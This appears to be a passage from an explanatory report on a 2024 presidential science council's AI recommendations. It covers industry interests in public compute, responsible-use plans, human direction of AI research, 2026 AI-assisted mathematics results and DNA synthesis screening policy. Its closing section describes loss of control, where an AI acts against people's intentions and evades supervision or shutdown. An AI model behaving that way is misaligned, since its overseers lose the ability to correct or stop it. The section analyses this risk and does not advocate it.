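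Companies are also prominent in the Genesis Mission, making up 157 of the 342 institutions in the energy department's first awards, although they lead only 19 of the 278 projects. These figures show that agencies are working with industry on a large scale, but whether the partners followed the advice on incentives and licensing depends on the terms of each agreement.

### Do technology companies gain from public compute?

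Five of the working group's ten members worked for companies, including four at firms that sell AI chips or computing services: Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Google. The group's first recommendation was that the government pay for more computing.

A public facility could threaten such companies in some ways. It would help universities keep researchers whom companies want to hire, and give start-ups and small businesses an alternative to commercial suppliers. More independent testing would expose flaws in commercial models. Greene told the council that open-source models powerful enough for research would emerge and prevent dependence on a few private companies. That would be unattractive to a company that sells access to closed models.

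But the task force did not design NAIRR as a government rival to the technology industry. Under its plan, the organization running NAIRR would buy computing as a service, including cloud computing, from outside providers, and most of the $2.6 billion would pay for such resources. Cloud companies could compete for that money. Chip makers could gain even when a university or national laboratory ran the machines, because it would have to buy the processors. Companies that donate resources also benefit, because students and researchers learn to use their products.

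The industry has generally acted as though it expects to gain. Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI joined the pilot as partners. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, among the supporters. The potential gain is clearest for Nvidia and AMD, which can sell chips to both public and private customers. Microsoft and Google have more divided interests because they rent out computing but also sell their own models.

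Dally's appeal for immediate funding thus matched his employer's interests. Horvitz's employer also stood to gain, though his recorded remarks were about responsible AI and access for poorly equipped regions. These interests don't make the recommendation wrong, and people without them had made it earlier. The task force, whose 12 members came equally from universities, government and private organizations, published its plan four months before the working group existed.

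NAIRR is currently too small to be a serious competitor to these companies or an important customer. Nvidia's contribution to OMAI alone is more than twice what Congress provided for the pilot in 2026.

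## The report on responsible use, human direction and biological misuse

Wider access to AI also means that more scientists could make mistakes with it. The council's fourth recommendation was for researchers to plan for AI's risks from the start of a project. Its fifth was for them to experiment with AI assistants while people kept directing the research. The council discussed biological misuse only briefly, but Horvitz has since taken a public position on the subject.

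### Errors that spread

Scientists build on each other's findings, data and models, so PCAST feared that careless use of AI in one project could damage a whole field. A model trained on unrepresentative data may give biased results. It may also fit its training data so closely that it fails on new cases, which is known as overfitting. Other researchers may be unable to repeat a result or check it against a simulation or laboratory experiment. Many models also give answers without indicating how uncertain those answers are.

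The council supported using synthetic data to protect privacy and to fill gaps in real data. But if a team releases artificial records without a label, others may mistake them for observations and train new models on them, which carries errors from the model that generated the records into later work. The council called this "data pollution" and wanted researchers to label synthetic data permanently. It also asked NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support research on telling synthetic data from real data, and on standard tests of accuracy, fairness and reproducibility.

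### Responsible AI use plans

The council recommended that funding agencies "consider updating" their guidelines on research conduct to require researchers who use AI to submit a responsible AI use plan. The plan would assess the risks, describe how the team will reduce them and explain how people will supervise any automated step. One suggested model was the data management plan, a short document in which applicants explain how they will store and share their data. To limit paperwork, agencies would list the main risks themselves and offer standard ways of handling them.

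Suppose a university team wants to train a model on records from three hospitals to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It also wants to add synthetic records for rare kinds of patients. This example is not the council's, but a plan that covered the council's concerns might look like this:

| Risk | What the team might promise |
|---|---|
| Bias | Report missed cases separately for each group of patients, including small ones |
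| Disclosure of private information | Keep the records on hospital computers and test whether the model can reproduce any of them |
| Results that others cannot repeat | Publish the code and the exact model version, and repeat the test at a fourth hospital |
| Synthetic data taken for real data | Label every artificial record and leave them all out of the final test |
| Harmful use | Forbid insurers to use the model to refuse patients |
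| Lack of supervision | Have a doctor review every alert, and name a person who can switch the system off |

Some of these promises are hard to check, and the council did not explain who would confirm that a team had kept them or what would happen if it had not. Standard wording would save time, but it would let applicants copy a plan without thinking about it. A plan is most useful when it commits the team to something reviewers can look up later, such as the error rate at the fourth hospital.

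It is unclear whether any federal agency has made such plans a general condition of funding. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as applicants' original ideas. That rule applies to writing proposals, not to conducting the research, which was the council's concern.

The government has gone further in biology. A July 2026 White House policy on high-risk life sciences research includes monitoring AI dangers, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for evaluating and reporting on such research. The policy is similar to the council's idea of assessing risks in advance, but it targets dangerous experiments and would not cover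 a biased sepsis model.

### Responsibility, confidence and attribution

At the council's meeting on 23 April 2024, Horvitz said that scientists must take responsibility for using AI tools well and looking for possible downsides, whether or not the models are open source. He also wanted model builders to ask scientists what they need for scientific integrity. He named two needs himself: well-calibrated confidence, and attribution, which lets users see where the information behind an answer comes from. This account comes from PCAST's minutes, which spell his name "Horwitz" in these passages.

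Scientists cannot always carry this responsibility. They cannot inspect the training data of a closed model, and the council itself had argued that such models are hard to check. The remark also serves the interests of Microsoft, which sells access to AI models, although Horvitz did ask developers to do their part.

Other members disagreed about how hard the checking would be. William Press had asked a language model to write code to analyze census data, then asked how he could tell whether the code introduced bias. The model wrote a second program to check for it. Press concluded that AI tools can examine their own work without the pride a human author might feel. Saul Perlmutter was more worried that the tools could leave people "armed but dangerous", able to produce what looks like real analysis but answers the wrong question. He described new courses in which students solve a problem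 with AI and then look for the traps they fell into.

A model is well calibrated if the predictions it gives a 30 percent chance turn out to be true 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose a chemist can afford to test 200 compounds, and a model gives each a 30 percent chance of working. If the model is well calibrated, about 60 will work. If the true rate is 10 percent, only about 20 will, and the chemist may have spent the budget on the wrong compounds.

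Scientists need a model that is well calibrated and also gives higher probabilities to the compounds that work. If 10 percent of all compounds work, a model that gives every compound a 10 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

The council hoped that developers would attach well-calibrated confidence levels to AI outputs, which is consistent with Horvitz's own views. As its source on the subject, it cited a 2023 study of GPT-4 and medical questions that Horvitz co-wrote.

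### Assistants for scientists

The council argued for human direction partly because people and AI have different strengths. AI can search enormous data sets and repeat a task without tiring, while people can draw conclusions from little data, plan strategically and coordinate with others. The council therefore expected scientists working with AI to do better, in the near and medium term, than either scientists alone or fully automated systems. It also judged the generative AI of 2024 "far too unreliable" to operate continuously without human oversight, particularly in fields that depend on accuracy and replication.

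The council's fifth recommendation was that funding agencies encourage experiments with AI assistants but not require them. It also called for agencies, universities and journals to give more credit for work that traditional measures of productivity overlook, such as preparing a good data set or training an AI system with expert feedback. Young scientists should continue to learn some research by hand, it said, so that they could recognize an AI tool's mistakes.

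Among its sources the council cited an essay that Horvitz wrote with Abigail Sellen, a Microsoft colleague. The citation supports only a remark that scientists already use language models routinely, but the essay is the fullest statement of his own views on human direction among the sources for the report. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, compared AI to an aircraft's co-pilot, who can take over tasks but leaves the critical decisions and final responsibility to the pilot. They drew four warnings from research on automation:

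- People are poor at watching a machine for rare faults. In a classic study, even motivated subjects struggled to keep their attention for more than about half an hour.
- Someone who has not been following the work may be unable to take over when it goes wrong. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, and the plane plunged 30,000 feet before they recovered.
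- Skills fade when a machine does the work, although people need those skills most when the machine fails.
- People tend to trust automated advice too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

These findings also make the council's own advice harder to follow. If AI does most of a project and a scientist only supervises, the scientist is in the position that Sellen and Horvitz warned about. They recommended keeping people active in the work and asking whether a computer should sometimes monitor the person instead. They conceded that human oversight does not always give better results, since machines can be more accurate at some predictions and diagnoses. They wanted to keep a person in charge partly because someone must be accountable.

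### The forecasts in 2026

The council expected AI to remain an assistant for a long time. It considered the full replacement of people by generative AI to be "largely in the realm of the far future", and thought expert supervision of automated laboratories would be essential for decades. It also called the AI tools of 2024 weak at creativity and high-level strategy.

That description was out of date by October 2026, thirty months after the report, when Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The 3-SAT problem asks whether a set of logical conditions, each with three parts, can all be true at once. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with n, the number of variables. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every fixed c above zero, so the assumption is false. An internal version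 of Anthropic's Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is closer to what the council had in mind. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November 2026 after working on it with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but only up to a point. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

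Both results show that the council underestimated how soon AI would produce original ideas of the highest difficulty, but not that AI can replace people in science generally. A mathematical argument can be tested entirely on a computer, whereas a new battery material has to be made and measured. Tao told the council that laboratory experiments are the final test for materials, and Greene thought people must take part in every step of discovering them. The forecast about laboratories covers decades, so it is too early to judge.

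The council also held that human scientists *should* direct research, a value judgment that advances in AI can't disprove. Even if a machine is better at finding answers, people may want to choose which questions science pursues, or to have someone answer for the consequences. In 2024 the council could also say that people were needed because AI was unreliable and uncreative. That argument is weaker now, so the case for human direction has to rest on the other reasons.

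The council's advice on checking AI has held up better. It recommended combining generative AI with formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of an argument against fixed logical rules. Tao made the same case at the April meeting. The Riemann proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for such checks. That is far more than anyone could read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, as they explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI's separate work on 3-SAT also came with a machine-checked proof.

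With formal verification, mathematicians don't have to trust the AI or watch it work, which avoids much of the attention problem that Sellen and Horvitz describe. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Most sciences have no equally complete test, so they still need the council's other safeguards, such as independent replication.

### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

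PCAST was enthusiastic about using AI to design proteins for vaccines and medicines. It warned in a single paragraph that the same methods could help someone create a new toxin or make an infectious disease more harmful, by accident or on purpose. It called for screening, monitoring and prompt response, but did not say who should do the screening or whether the law should require it.

This is hard to reconcile with the council's support for open models. The council accepted that some models and data would need restrictions, and that the public should not have unlimited access to every kind of biological research. When the co-chair Frances Arnold asked how open resources could also be secure, Greene replied that this still had to be worked out.

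Horvitz was slightly more specific, telling the meeting that OSTP, the National Security Council and NIST would be considering what was needed in new screening tools for DNA synthesis. In this screening, companies check each order for dangerous sequences and check who is placing it. Screening matters because a digital design is harmless until someone makes it. Horvitz described the agencies' work but did not say what the rules should be.

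Nucleic acid screening is older than generative AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups developed screening software for voluntary use in the following years. In 2025 Horvitz and other researchers published a study in *Science* on how to strengthen such software against misuse of AI protein design.

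### Screening rules since 2024

OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, the same day as the council's report. The framework cites Executive Order 14110 as its origin, so the council's report cannot have caused it. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, scientists with federal life sciences funding were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from suppliers who followed the framework.

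In May 2025, after revoking the executive order, President Trump told OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but OSTP missed the deadline. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP that more than 400 days had passed and it was still unclear whether a new framework existed.

Earlier that month, Horvitz had signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The signatories wanted suppliers to check sequences and customers, and to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that got through. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA.

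The signatories called the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological threats "genuinely mixed". They argued that the case for screening does not depend on that evidence, because the danger had long been known. This position is stronger and clearer than anything Horvitz said in April 2024, and unlike the report, it carries his name as an individual. It also suits AI companies, since the duty to screen would fall on DNA suppliers. But some of the largest suppliers already screen voluntarily, and a legal requirement would stop competitors from saving money by skipping screening.

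The White House issued its new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit whose chief executive also signed the letter, explains the main changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Scientists with federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use NIST-verified screening systems and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified system has not authorized. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

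The new rules differ from the earlier framework in that the government will test the screening systems and punish violations, rather than rely largely on suppliers' own statements. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, describes the new rules as the first to make screening compulsory for federally funded researchers, but the funding condition of 2024 had already done so.

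Biosecurity experts quoted in the same article welcomed the policy but found gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that it covers only federally funded researchers, and that someone could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it does not apply to the many benchtop machines already in use, or outside the United States. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would have enough money for its new duties. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about other countries, because foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers.

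The rules still do not cover private laboratories and could be changed by a future president. Bills in the Senate (S. 3741) and the House (H.R. 10197) could extend screening to the whole market, and until one passes, the government will not have done what Horvitz and the other signatories asked for.

### Loss of control over advanced AI

The report does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of an advanced AI system, where it acts against their intentions and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. The council came closest when it observed that science fiction often portrays AI as fully autonomous and that some supporters of the technology want such automation, but said this was not the future it envisioned. The council was giving its view of what people should want, and did not address whether they could keep control. Its advice on supervision is about catching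 mistakes, and assumes that the AI does nothing to avoid being caught.

Biden had asked only about AI in research, which explains much of this. Executive Order 14110 itself listed the evasion of human control among the dangers of the most powerful models, and required their developers to report safety test results to the government. The council could reasonably assume that others were dealing with the problem.

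But the request does not explain why the council left out loss of control entirely. Other parts of the order also dealt with biological misuse, and the council still gave that a paragraph. The council looked far ahead when describing benefits, imagining new particles discovered in the 2040s. Loss of control is also relevant to research, because AI that can do science may help to build more capable AI. The council probably left it out partly because it expected AI only to assist scientists for decades, which would make losing control seem a remote concern.

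None of this reveals what Horvitz thought. The minutes of 23 April record no remark from him on loss of control.
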